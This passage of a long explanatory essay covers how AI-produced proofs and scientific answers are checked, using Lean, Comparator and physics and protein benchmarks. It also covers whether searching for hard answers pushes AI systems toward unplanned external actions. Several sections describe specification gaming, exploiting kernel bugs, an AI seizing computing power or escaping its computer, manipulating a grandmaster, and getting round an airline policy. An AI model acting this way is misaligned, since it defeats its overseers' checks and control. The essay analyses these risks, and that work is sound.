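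Buzzard also looked at the October papers from OpenAI. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. This isn't cheating, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. But a reader who assumed that the kernel had accepted the main theorem whenever a paper came with Lean code would have been wrong about one time in eight.

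### Comparing the proof with the question

A program called Comparator deals with the third question and part of the fourth. The user writes a file called the challenge, which states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The other party supplies a solution, which should contain the same theorem with a proof. As Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes it, the program then works through these steps:

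1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer that limits what a program can change.
2. It exports the compiled challenge as plain data, again in a sandbox.
3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both exports.
5. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the user has permitted.
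6. It runs the exported solution through the kernel, and through a second kernel if the user wants one.

If every step succeeds, the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, with no extra axioms. The fourth step matters because a solution could use the name "RiemannHypothesis" for something trivial. The theorem would then look right to a reader, and the kernel would accept it.

The sandbox is there because compiling a Lean file can run code that does things unrelated to mathematics. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox first, since such code could in theory delete all his files. Comparator's documentation warns users not to compile an untrusted solution beforehand, because it might alter their copy of the challenge and make them check the wrong theorem. The export avoids these risks because it contains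 only the definitions and terms for a kernel to read. For this reason, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the kernels on an export for the Riemann hypothesis.

Comparator cannot check whether the user asked the right question. Its documentation gives an example in which the solver must define a statement P and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when P is true. The person who set the challenge wants P to be "true" or "false", which would settle the problem. But the solver can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself. The theorem then becomes that the hypothesis is true exactly when it is true, which takes one line to prove.

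The kernel correctly accepts this proof, and the axioms and definitions are all in order. The mistake is in the challenge, which permitted more answers than its author had considered, much like the airline's policy. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task in a way its setter did not intend. The documentation therefore requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

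### Errors in the kernel

A prover could also win by exploiting a bug in the kernel that lets it "prove" any statement. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Both Lean's kernel and an independent one, nanoda, accepted the disproof, but it was wrong.

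In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who helped create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, uses the episode to criticise Lean's design. He thinks Lean puts too much into its kernel, and he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main one missed. He compares the second checker to a spare car that someone tows everywhere, but which also fails to start when the first one breaks down.

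de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, draws a different lesson. The false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each kernel, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Lean's developers fixed the other within an hour of the report. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof, which seems a good reason to keep using several checkers, but only if people keep them current.

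Lean's developers have since added kernels that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces one called con-leche. Claude wrote it under heavy human supervision, and also proved that any set of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in ordinary set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Con-leche later helped to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was also Claude's work. Kernels written independently by people accepted the same proof, which makes it less worrying that one piece of Claude's work was checking another.

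The worry that AI systems would cheat by exploiting bugs in Lean became common in 2026, as models got better at finding bugs and began to write very long proofs. But Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, had not seen an AI agent try this unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he calls the apparent examples publicity stunts. His experience cannot rule out unnoticed cases, but it is better evidence than the stunts.

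### When the written argument is different

People often use Lean to check a proof that already exists in ordinary language. An AI translates the proof into Lean, and if Lean's kernel accepts the translation, they conclude that the original was correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why that conclusion does not follow.

Their simplest example is the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a bad proof that factors it as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. They then asked a version of ChatGPT to turn this argument into a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a valid proof using the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The Lean proof was correct, but the argument they had submitted was still wrong.

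An AI translating a written proof into Lean can depart from the original argument because the translation is judged by whether Lean's kernel accepts it. The AI keeps revising its Lean proof until it passes, and nothing in the procedure tests whether the proof still follows the text. If the text contains an error, a faithful translation will never compile, so the AI has to find a different argument to succeed.

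The same thing happened on a larger scale with a result that OpenAI announced in September 2026, about solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow that blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and it uses a different infinite series to reach its bound. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the final theorem. One extra derivative is a small difference, but a mathematician who borrowed the lemma from the paper would be relying on an estimate that Lean had not checked.

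They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks for a way to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do that in every case. But this result covers the worst texts anyone could write, so it is little help in estimating how often translation fails on ordinary papers. The examples are more useful evidence, though they contain too few errors to give a rate.

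Alpöge avoided the problem by publishing no written proof, so readers had no argument to follow. Torres points out that this left only the Lean statement to check.

### Understanding the proof and how it was found

Even before AI systems could write long formal proofs, people had found that they could check a proof without fully understanding it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had small doubts about one of his own theorems and asked for a formal check. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team under Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Scholze, at least, knew how the argument was meant to work, but Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end.

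Benjamin Friedman, writing for Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this basically an appeal to authority. In his stricter sense, he doesn't know that a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. That test seems too strict for someone who only wants to use the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and each can now drop the assumption whether or not its author understands the new proof. Friedman's standard is more reasonable for someone who hopes to apply an idea from the proof to another problem.

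Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results that appeared on 20 November by how "digested" they were. In Torres's summary, a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids came first, then a readable but incomplete one about the Navier–Stokes equations, and then the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. Aaronson expects people will need years to extract its ideas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has made a start with a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses. The guide doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so a reader who wants certainty still has to rely on the Lean code.

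The kernel's check also doesn't show how a system found its proof. Someone who receives only the export cannot tell how long the search took, how much a person helped, or whether the system took any actions outside itself during it. None of that affects whether the theorem is true, but it can matter a great deal for judging the system. Yudkowsky's reaction to the Riemann proof was mostly about the methods behind it. He expects them to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, and he fears that this includes making better AI.

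## Designs and hypotheses that must be tested in the world

Lean's kernel can check a proof using only the theorem and the proof itself, often within minutes. Most of the answers people hope to get from AI require more information to check. Whether a drug works, for example, depends on facts about cells and patients that the text of its design does not contain. Checking such an answer requires an expert, a laboratory or a clinical trial, and costs far more than running Lean.

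Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent discoveries made with AI have come in areas where people can verify results fairly quickly, such as mathematics. AI may be better at mathematics than at biology, but slower checking in biology would produce the same pattern even if AI were equally good at both, because people don't count an untested hypothesis as a discovery.

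Some answers take more work to check than others. Calculations that another expert can redo in a day or so take more work than formal proofs, molecules that somebody has to make take more than calculations, and hypotheses that need months or years of experiments take more still. A well-documented example of each appeared in autumn 2026. In these examples, the tests that took more work also covered less of what people wanted to know.

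### Calculations that an expert can redo

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied problems whose answers they knew but nobody else could guess or look up. Some took results from their notes, but more often they altered a calculation from a recent paper so that the old answer no longer applied.

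In one problem, the solver must repeat a published calculation about black holes in four spacetime dimensions instead of five. The equations are easy to adapt, but no formula solves them, so the solver must also write a program that solves them numerically and handles points where they break down. A co-author of the original paper took about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have taken several days.

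The grading compared only numbers. Physicists usually give such results as formulas, and two correct formulas can look different, so Chandra and colleagues added specific values to the questions. One specialist had asked for the rate at which axions, a hypothetical particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final question also specifies the axion's speed and the solid's refractive index, and asks for the rate at two masses. A program can compare two numbers instantly, and a guess is very unlikely to match.

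OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at an average cost of about $2.30 each, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, while the weakest of the five systems, GLM 5.3, solved 21 with web search and 26 without it. Each system had one attempt per problem in each condition, so small differences mean little. Overall, web access made little difference, probably because the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

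Astra's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the specialists' solutions. Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in those solutions. After the corrections, Astra's answers were right in all of these cases.

People could fix the answer key because redoing a calculation takes fairly little work. But the specialists had a reason to recheck an answer only when Astra disagreed with it, so a mistake that a specialist and Astra shared would have counted as a correct answer. Two independent calculations would rarely go wrong in the same way, but some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so not all of the calculations were fully independent. Other physics tests have faulty grading too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts who re-graded such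 tests found broken evaluations, along with near-perfect scores on leading benchmarks.

No system solved the remaining problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The problem's author had started from the equation. The intended solution plays a little on the wording of the question, so it is hard to tell whether the systems lacked the necessary knowledge of physics or took the question too literally.

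Even a perfect answer key would not show whether a question was worth asking. Chandra and colleagues describe their collection as "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known techniques to a slightly different case. In their experience, AI systems have poor taste in choosing problems, and when a problem proves too hard, they seldom find an easier one that is just as interesting, as a good physicist would. They say they cannot quantify this. If they are right, this may help explain why systems that calculate as well as world experts had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own.

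### Proteins that somebody has to make

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it will stick to. Many drugs work by sticking to a signalling protein in the body and blocking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports that general-purpose language models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task that usually requires specialised biology models.

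In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), describes how it approached one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα. The model first proposed how the new protein and the receptor might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the fit. Specialised models supplied the final amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates to test. Onava, a protein company, tested them in the laboratory. Two further experiments started from existing antibodies or from nanobodies (small antibody fragments).

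| What the AI designed | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

Only 35 of the new small proteins (11 percent) worked, although software had already selected all of those tested as promising. Nobody could have identified the 35 by reading the designs. That success rate is still useful, because a laboratory that can test a few hundred proteins may need only one that works. The rates for antibodies are much higher, probably because the model was altering molecules that already worked.

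凤凰网 also compares the 11 percent with the 19 percent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. The comparison is rough because results vary widely between targets, so a study with easier targets would get a higher percentage even if its designs were no better. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 successes were for one target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA.

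Designs can also be tested more cheaply in software. On MotifBench, a benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7 percent of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The laboratory results deserve more weight because the benchmark designs were assessed only by computer and because, as oaoage mentions, some of the benchmark results may be partly due to memorised examples.

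The laboratory tested only whether the proteins bound to their targets, so nobody yet knows whether any of the 35 that did would make a good drug. A protein that passes may also bind to things it shouldn't, fall apart too quickly, fail to block the signal or harm the patient. Each possibility requires another test, and the later tests involve animals and people.

AI can also speed up parts of the testing. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic describes giving Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a compound, which chemists use to identify it and determine its purity. The model returned its results in about 20 minutes and put the purity at 96.4 percent, almost exactly the laboratory's figure. But somebody still had to make and measure the compound, as is the case for most proteins unless robots do the work.

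### An enzyme with an unknown function

CRISPR, which biologists now use to edit genes, began as a puzzling pattern of repeats in the DNA of bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that AI agents found another puzzling pattern, this time in viruses that infect bacteria.

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, the preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues behind the announcement, explains why such patterns are easy to miss. Databases of genetic sequences hold billions of proteins, so biologists search them with programs that sort sequences by features chosen in advance. These programs overlook any oddity that their designers did not expect. An expert reading the sequences might notice it, but no expert can read billions of them.

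Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and had Claude agents survey the DNA around them across 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search used about 950 agents and lasted 21 hours, according to Hunt (2026) in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. It found 3,500 candidate systems, which were narrowed down to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

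One of the best candidates came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses. The gene for the enzyme was next to a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. Records of the agents' sessions show that Claude noticed the repeats by examining the DNA itself. Yoon and colleagues named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) notes that people did all the work in Anthropic's laboratory. The evidence so far shows that the repeats are highly active when such a virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that they appear as separate units. This suggests that the enzyme works with a set of different RNA molecules, much as CRISPR does, and makes it unlikely that the pattern is a meaningless feature of the sequence, but it does not show what the system is for.

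Finding that out could take a long time. Biologists first reported CRISPR repeats in 1987 but didn't show by experiment until 2007 that the repeats help bacteria resist viruses. AI may shorten the process, but for now Claude has given biologists a good question about ART and no answer. Such a question can still be valuable, as the one about CRISPR was.

There is also a dispute about who found ART first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told Hunt that ART was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) traces his claim to that research, and Bot Mutiny reports that the team had studied the enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New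 York Times article, reports that the team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Experiments on the enzyme cannot settle this, because they would give the same results whoever found it. The session records are better evidence. Yoon and colleagues also traced Claude's recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which is consistent with the model detecting the pattern at the time rather than recalling it. This finding does less to answer Mestre's point about guidance. Anthropic says its scientists gave only "high-level direction", but they chose which family of enzymes to search, and much of the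 skill in such a discovery may lie in knowing where to look.

ART could have been a novel answer for Anthropic's biologists, but not for the team in Copenhagen, who already had it on their list. The list was unpublished, so nobody at Anthropic could have found it by searching the literature.

### Answers that are dangerous to know

In all these cases, the AI supplied information and people decided what to do with it. A system that only gives answers can still be harmful, because a correct and useful answer can also be dangerous. One example is a discovery in cryptography that became public in December 2026.

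Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone who learns a shortcut for one of these problems may be able to read messages or forge signatures that it was supposed to protect. On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed, and the statement does not suggest that any model had used them to break into anything.

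The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public learned of the discovery on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two official notices from that day that seemed to conflict. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that "American SI companies" (SI means "Super Intelligence") had reported discoveries affecting part of the cryptography people now rely on, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

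The joint statement says the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

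An attack on a cipher can be among the easiest answers to check, because someone who has it can run it and see whether it recovers the key. Everyone else has to trust the companies and the government. As the statement points out, people normally come to trust a cryptographic system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it. While the details of a weakness are secret, researchers can't examine it openly or judge for themselves how soon it might become a threat.

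Secrecy still seems reasonable here. Organisations need months or years to replace their encryption, while an attacker might need only a computer and the right method. Replacing it also doesn't protect old messages that somebody has already recorded and could decrypt later. Announcing that a weakness exists hints to attackers that it is worth searching for, but without an announcement few organisations would hurry to switch.

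In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that software for discovering drugs could also propose highly toxic molecules if its users set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. The software only produced a list, and the researchers did not make any of the molecules.

Both of the earlier tests for whether a system is an agent would class such software as harmless, like a pocket calculator. It passes the channel criterion because it only displays text, and the selection criterion because it picks molecules for their predicted properties and not for how people will react to the list. These criteria help people judge what a system might do, but the danger here comes from what the answer contains and what its readers want to do with it.

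An answer's danger also depends on how hard it is to use. Anyone who wants to use a toxic molecule must first make it, which takes equipment, materials and skill, and the attempt may fail, as most of OpenAI's proteins did. Exploiting a flaw in encryption might not require a laboratory. The delays in medical research also slow down people who would misuse it, and fields where answers are quick to test may offer less of this protection.

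Disconnecting an answer-only system from everything but a screen does little to reduce this kind of danger, because a reader can carry the information away. Its operators have to control who may ask questions, which questions the system will answer and who sees the results. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards cover only their own models, and anyone else with a capable enough model could find a mathematical weakness in the cryptography. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, highlights the companies' own warning that "American labs are not the only research labs".

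## Whether finding hard answers requires acting in unforeseen ways

People build an answer-only system so that only its answers can surprise them. But the system has to find those answers first, and for a hard problem this can mean weeks of reading, calculating and trial and error. Several writers have argued that such a search may lead to novel means even when nobody asked for anything but an answer. Their argument has three premises:

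1. To find a hard answer, a system needs a search that sets its own subgoals.
2. Such a search chooses what to read, compute and test.
3. Nobody knows how to keep a powerful search to internal actions, which change only the system's own reasoning.

If all three are true, a system may take external actions that its users never considered and still give them the kind of answer they wanted.

### The solution and the search

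Bostrom made an early version of the argument in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, in reply to the idea of tool AI. Although he agreed that no part of a spreadsheet program secretly wants to take over the world, he thought ordinary software was a poor model for a safe superintelligence. Such software often fails to behave as its programmers intended, and its failures are manageable only because it can't do very much.

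In traditional programming, someone has to understand a task well enough to write out every step. Machine learning takes over part of this work. A simple spam filter adjusts the weights on features that its programmer chose, and a more advanced one discovers new features itself. In the extreme case, programmers specify only what counts as success, and the system searches until it finds something that qualifies. Bostrom thought that a powerful enough search could cause trouble in two places.

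One danger is that the solution may meet the formal criterion in a way nobody wanted, as Layzell's radio did. An oracle doesn't remove this danger, since people may carry out the plan it reports.

The other is how the search is run. An AI doing a sophisticated search has to manage it, so it may start by planning which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. It judges such plans by how likely they are to produce an answer in time. A plan that begins with acquiring more computers, or getting rid of people who might interrupt, could do well by that standard.

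This second kind of trouble can affect even a system that selects its final answer purely for correctness, using V(x, y). The system still has to choose each step of its search, and an obvious rule is to take the step a with the highest P(success | a), where success means that the search ends with an answer V accepts. This probability depends on the world as well as on the problem. It rises if the computer runs faster and falls if somebody is about to switch it off. So the system can end up choosing steps for their effects on its environment.

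Bostrom did not expect this from the programs of 2014. He wrote that a machine would probably need to represent the world about as richly as a normal adult does even to come up with such a plan. That requirement was more reassuring then than it is now. He also concluded that if a powerful search is likely to produce agent-like behaviour anyway, it could be safer to build an agent deliberately, with its values in a known place where programmers can inspect them. Current language models have no such place, which makes his advice hard to follow.

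### Reading about boron

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a version of the argument in which someone asks an AI for a plan to build nanobots. Leaving aside misuse by other people, he sees two ways this could cause an accident. The AI might hand over a booby trap that looks like a nanobot plan, or it might hack its way out of its computer while everyone thinks it is still working on the plan.

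Byrnes thinks the second accident could happen because only something agent-like that is trying to produce a plan can come up with one that needs new insights. It would have a set of possible actions, such as rereading a particular article or thinking through a possibility. It would also need to set itself side projects, such as understanding boron chemistry better, and judge which were worth the time. These are all internal actions, and he writes that there would be nothing to worry about if the AI kept to them. But seizing more computing power can help it understand boron chemistry, just as reading an article can. As far as he knows, nobody can build a powerful agent that would definitely always keep to the internal actions.

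The two steps serve the same purpose, so a system that has learned only which steps are useful has no basis for treating them differently. They differ in their effects outside the system, and its developers have to separately make it take those effects into account.

Byrnes is asking for a guarantee, however, and we can't infer from the lack of one how often a system would fail. People rely on many machines without such a guarantee. The argument is more worrying for systems powerful enough that a single failure could be irreversible, because nobody could then learn from early failures.

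With their users' permission, AI systems already take some external actions to find answers, such as fetching an article over a network. The practical question is whether such a system takes only the external actions its users had in mind.

### Intellectual problems and outcomes in the world

In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the issue in a long typed conversation. Ngo hoped that AI systems would do most of the work of making more powerful AI safe. He thought this seemed less dangerous because it was more like "solving intellectual problems" than "achieving outcomes in the world". Yudkowsky replied that every AI output has outcomes in the world. He argued that if a powerful mind with the wrong aims can set off dangerous chains of events through its outputs, describing those outputs as intellectual problems in a code comment makes no difference.

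This reply is not enough on its own. A calculator's output also has consequences, but nobody worries about them because the calculator does not select its output to bring them about. Yudkowsky also argued that some problems require a powerful mind to think about subjects that, once understood, make dangerous strategies easy to find. His examples were writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. He compared hoping to separate the useful ability from the dangerous one to hoping to build a system that drives red cars very well but cannot drive blue ones.

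The comparison is persuasive about what a system could do, but a driver who can drive a blue car might never do so. Yudkowsky allowed for this, saying that people could try to align a system to refuse to drive blue cars but could not count on it being unable to drive them. The disagreement is therefore about which abilities develop together and how reliably training can keep a system from using the ones nobody wants it to use.

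Ngo thought the ability to reason was easier to separate from the pursuit of goals than Yudkowsky did. Humans evolved while trying to survive, but developers can train an AI mainly to make predictions. Such an AI might understand the world much better than people do while having far less of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Ngo saw GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as some evidence for this, because it could do various reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as a huge collection of memorised shallow patterns, and therefore a poor guide to systems that could solve deeper problems.

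Ngo also said he would have been much less optimistic if developers could not train language models to reason without first training them on tasks in complex environments. Developers now use such training heavily. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that they place leading models in copies of real software projects and reward them when their repairs pass a set of tests. Language models could reason to some extent without this training, so Ngo's condition does not strictly hold, but the systems that now do the hardest work are closer to meeting it than GPT-3 was.

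The two came closest to agreeing about mathematics. Ngo thought an AI trained on theorems set by another AI could become far better than any human at proving them without acquiring goals about the real world. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers, would somehow save the world, there would be a plausible way to get one. People could try to build a shallow mind that had memorised an enormous number of proof patterns by training against itself. He was not sure this would work, and he did not think making advanced AI safe was a similar kind of task.

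### From chess to the galaxy

The debate continued on the forum LessWrong in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation between the writer Raemon and the researcher John Wentworth that applies the argument to plans instead of agents. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He says most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values. An oracle that only prints plans has to search the same list. He thinks much of the danger comes from the difficulty of finding a good plan among so many bad ones, and that people are mistaken to attribute it to an AI that decides and acts.

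In reply, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with eight other tasks. The table combines two pairs of similar tasks and shows how the first and third premises apply to each row.

| Task | Must the search set its own subgoals? | Would external actions help? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Beat a grandmaster at chess | No, a fixed procedure is enough | Not within the game |
| B. Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Perhaps | Yes, by studying or influencing readers |
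| C. Prove the Riemann hypothesis | Yes | Mainly by providing more computing power |
| D, F. Found a company worth a billion or ten trillion dollars | Yes | Yes, at every stage |
| E. Cure cancer | Yes | Yes, through experiments |
| G, I. Take over the USA or the galaxy | Yes | The task consists of them |
| H. Solve the problem of aligning AI | Yes | Yes, through experiments on AI systems |

Ngo thought that Wentworth's argument failed clearly for chess, very likely for the poem and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede it for conquering the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, so by itself it cannot explain why curing cancer should be like conquering the galaxy rather than like winning at chess.

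Chess programs cast doubt on the first premise. One person in the discussion pointed out that a program for any of these tasks would have to search through actions and evaluate their consequences, as chess programs do. But chess programs search through moves by a procedure their programmers designed, and they don't choose intermediate goals such as studying endgames first. A search can therefore beat every human, and find novel answers such as AlphaGo's move 37, without setting subgoals.

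So "hard" in the first premise has to mean more than "too hard for people". The premise is more plausible for a task with obstacles so varied that nobody can list them in advance. Curing cancer has no exact recipe to follow, as baking a cake does. A system could not store a response to every obstacle it might meet, so it would have to work out each response as needed, guided by the goal. This seems right for cancer research, though it leaves open how much of the work people could do by choosing the subgoals themselves.

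Even in chess, an oracle becomes more dangerous if someone asks it the wrong question. Another participant imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle suggests asking him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about his affair and lets him win. The affair would be irrelevant if the oracle had to name the best move on the board instead.

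The discussion also produced a rule of thumb for the third premise: safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. By this rule, a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, but probably could not start a billion-dollar company. Ngo thought the rule made sense except for where it drew the line. He asked why danger should not begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky, and another participant admitted that nobody knows the threshold.

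How isolated a task is from the outside world seems to matter more than how difficult it is, because external actions that would not help a search are unlikely to be part of it. But no task is completely isolated, since more computing power helps with almost everything. One participant argued that a general AI asked to be the best at chess might, like a person, get a strong chess program or more resources instead of studying the game. Ngo agreed that a highly agentic, highly intelligent system would probably do undesirable things when given almost any task. Because the task would matter so little, he thought this behavior was weak evidence about the question he cared about, which was how agentic the first system able to do a particular task would have to be.

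### What the Riemann proof tested

The proof that Claude and Alpöge found provides an actual case of task C.

The case supports the first premise. The work took weeks and needed a new idea, so a fixed procedure is unlikely to have done it. Somebody or something had to keep choosing what to try next. Alpöge made some of those choices, but Claude was almost certainly conducting the kind of search the premise describes.

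The case also provides some evidence against the conclusion. Nobody has reported that Claude did anything unexpected outside the task while looking for the proof. If every system capable of such a proof also tended to seize computers or escape, someone would probably have noticed by now. Yudkowsky did not make so strong a claim, but the system he imagined for this kind of task was a shallow mind trained on proofs. Claude is a general system that people also use for writing software and answering questions, and it did the work without any visible harm, which goes beyond his example.

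It was a weak test of the third premise, because external actions could have helped Claude very little. No finished proof existed for Claude to find, and persuasion and bribery have no effect on Lean's kernel. Claude's developer could simply give it more computing power. The most obvious remaining shortcut was to exploit a bug in Lean, and Breitner had not seen AI agents try that without being asked. A system looking for a cancer treatment, by contrast, could benefit from money, equipment, tissue samples and other people's unpublished data.

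Ngo had also imagined someone watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans had not, because evolution had shaped their intelligence more for building civilisations than for mathematics. AI has come to mathematics first, which fits Ngo's suggestion that, relative to humans, AI could be much better at science than at taking over. But a participant in the same discussion warned that the order also depends on which of the two a species wanted to do. AI companies have worked hard to make their systems good at mathematics but have not tried to make them good at taking over.

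### Replies to the argument

Narrow systems are one way to avoid the third premise. A program that can only take steps in a proof has no external actions to choose from, apart from accidental physical effects like those in Layzell's laboratory. An ordinary constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions, already works like this. Its users can pause it halfway and predict exactly what it will do next, although they can't predict the result, so it can find a novel answer without using novel means. Eric Drexler made a broader case in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, where he argued that automated research could dramatically speed up AI development without general-purpose AI agents.

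The essayist Gwern disagrees. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs limited to pure computation will be less intelligent and less economically valuable than AIs that act and learn on their own. If so, narrow systems may be safe but will lose to their competitors. The Riemann proof supports Gwern's view, since mathematics was the most promising field for a narrow prover and a general system still found the proof first. But this evidence is limited, because the companies with the most money to spend on the problem were already building general systems for other reasons.

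In his own reply, Ngo expected an AI capable of groundbreaking science to be quite general by the standards of the time, but hoped it would still be relatively worse at the kinds of tasks involved in taking over the world. He conceded that this would stop helping at some point, because a sufficiently general system could take over easily even if it were better at something else. The crux is whether AI can do the most important scientific work before then. Rohin Shah, another researcher who joined the debate, expected AI to progress gradually from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, which would leave time to use the intermediate systems. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

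If AI had a comparative disadvantage at seizing power, that would be good news, but it would do little to rule out smaller surprises. Claude Opus 4.5 found a way around an airline's policy, which took no talent for gaining power.

A further reply is that developers could select research for its quality, which would make science like chess played purely on the board. They would reward a system for producing insights or plans with good properties, and ignore what happened when people used them. The advantage is that the system would then have no reason to choose an answer for its effect on readers.

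But a reward that depends only on the answer is the same whether the system worked the answer out or copied it from someone else's work. To keep the search within bounds, developers also have to look at the steps the system took.

### How often AI systems take shortcuts

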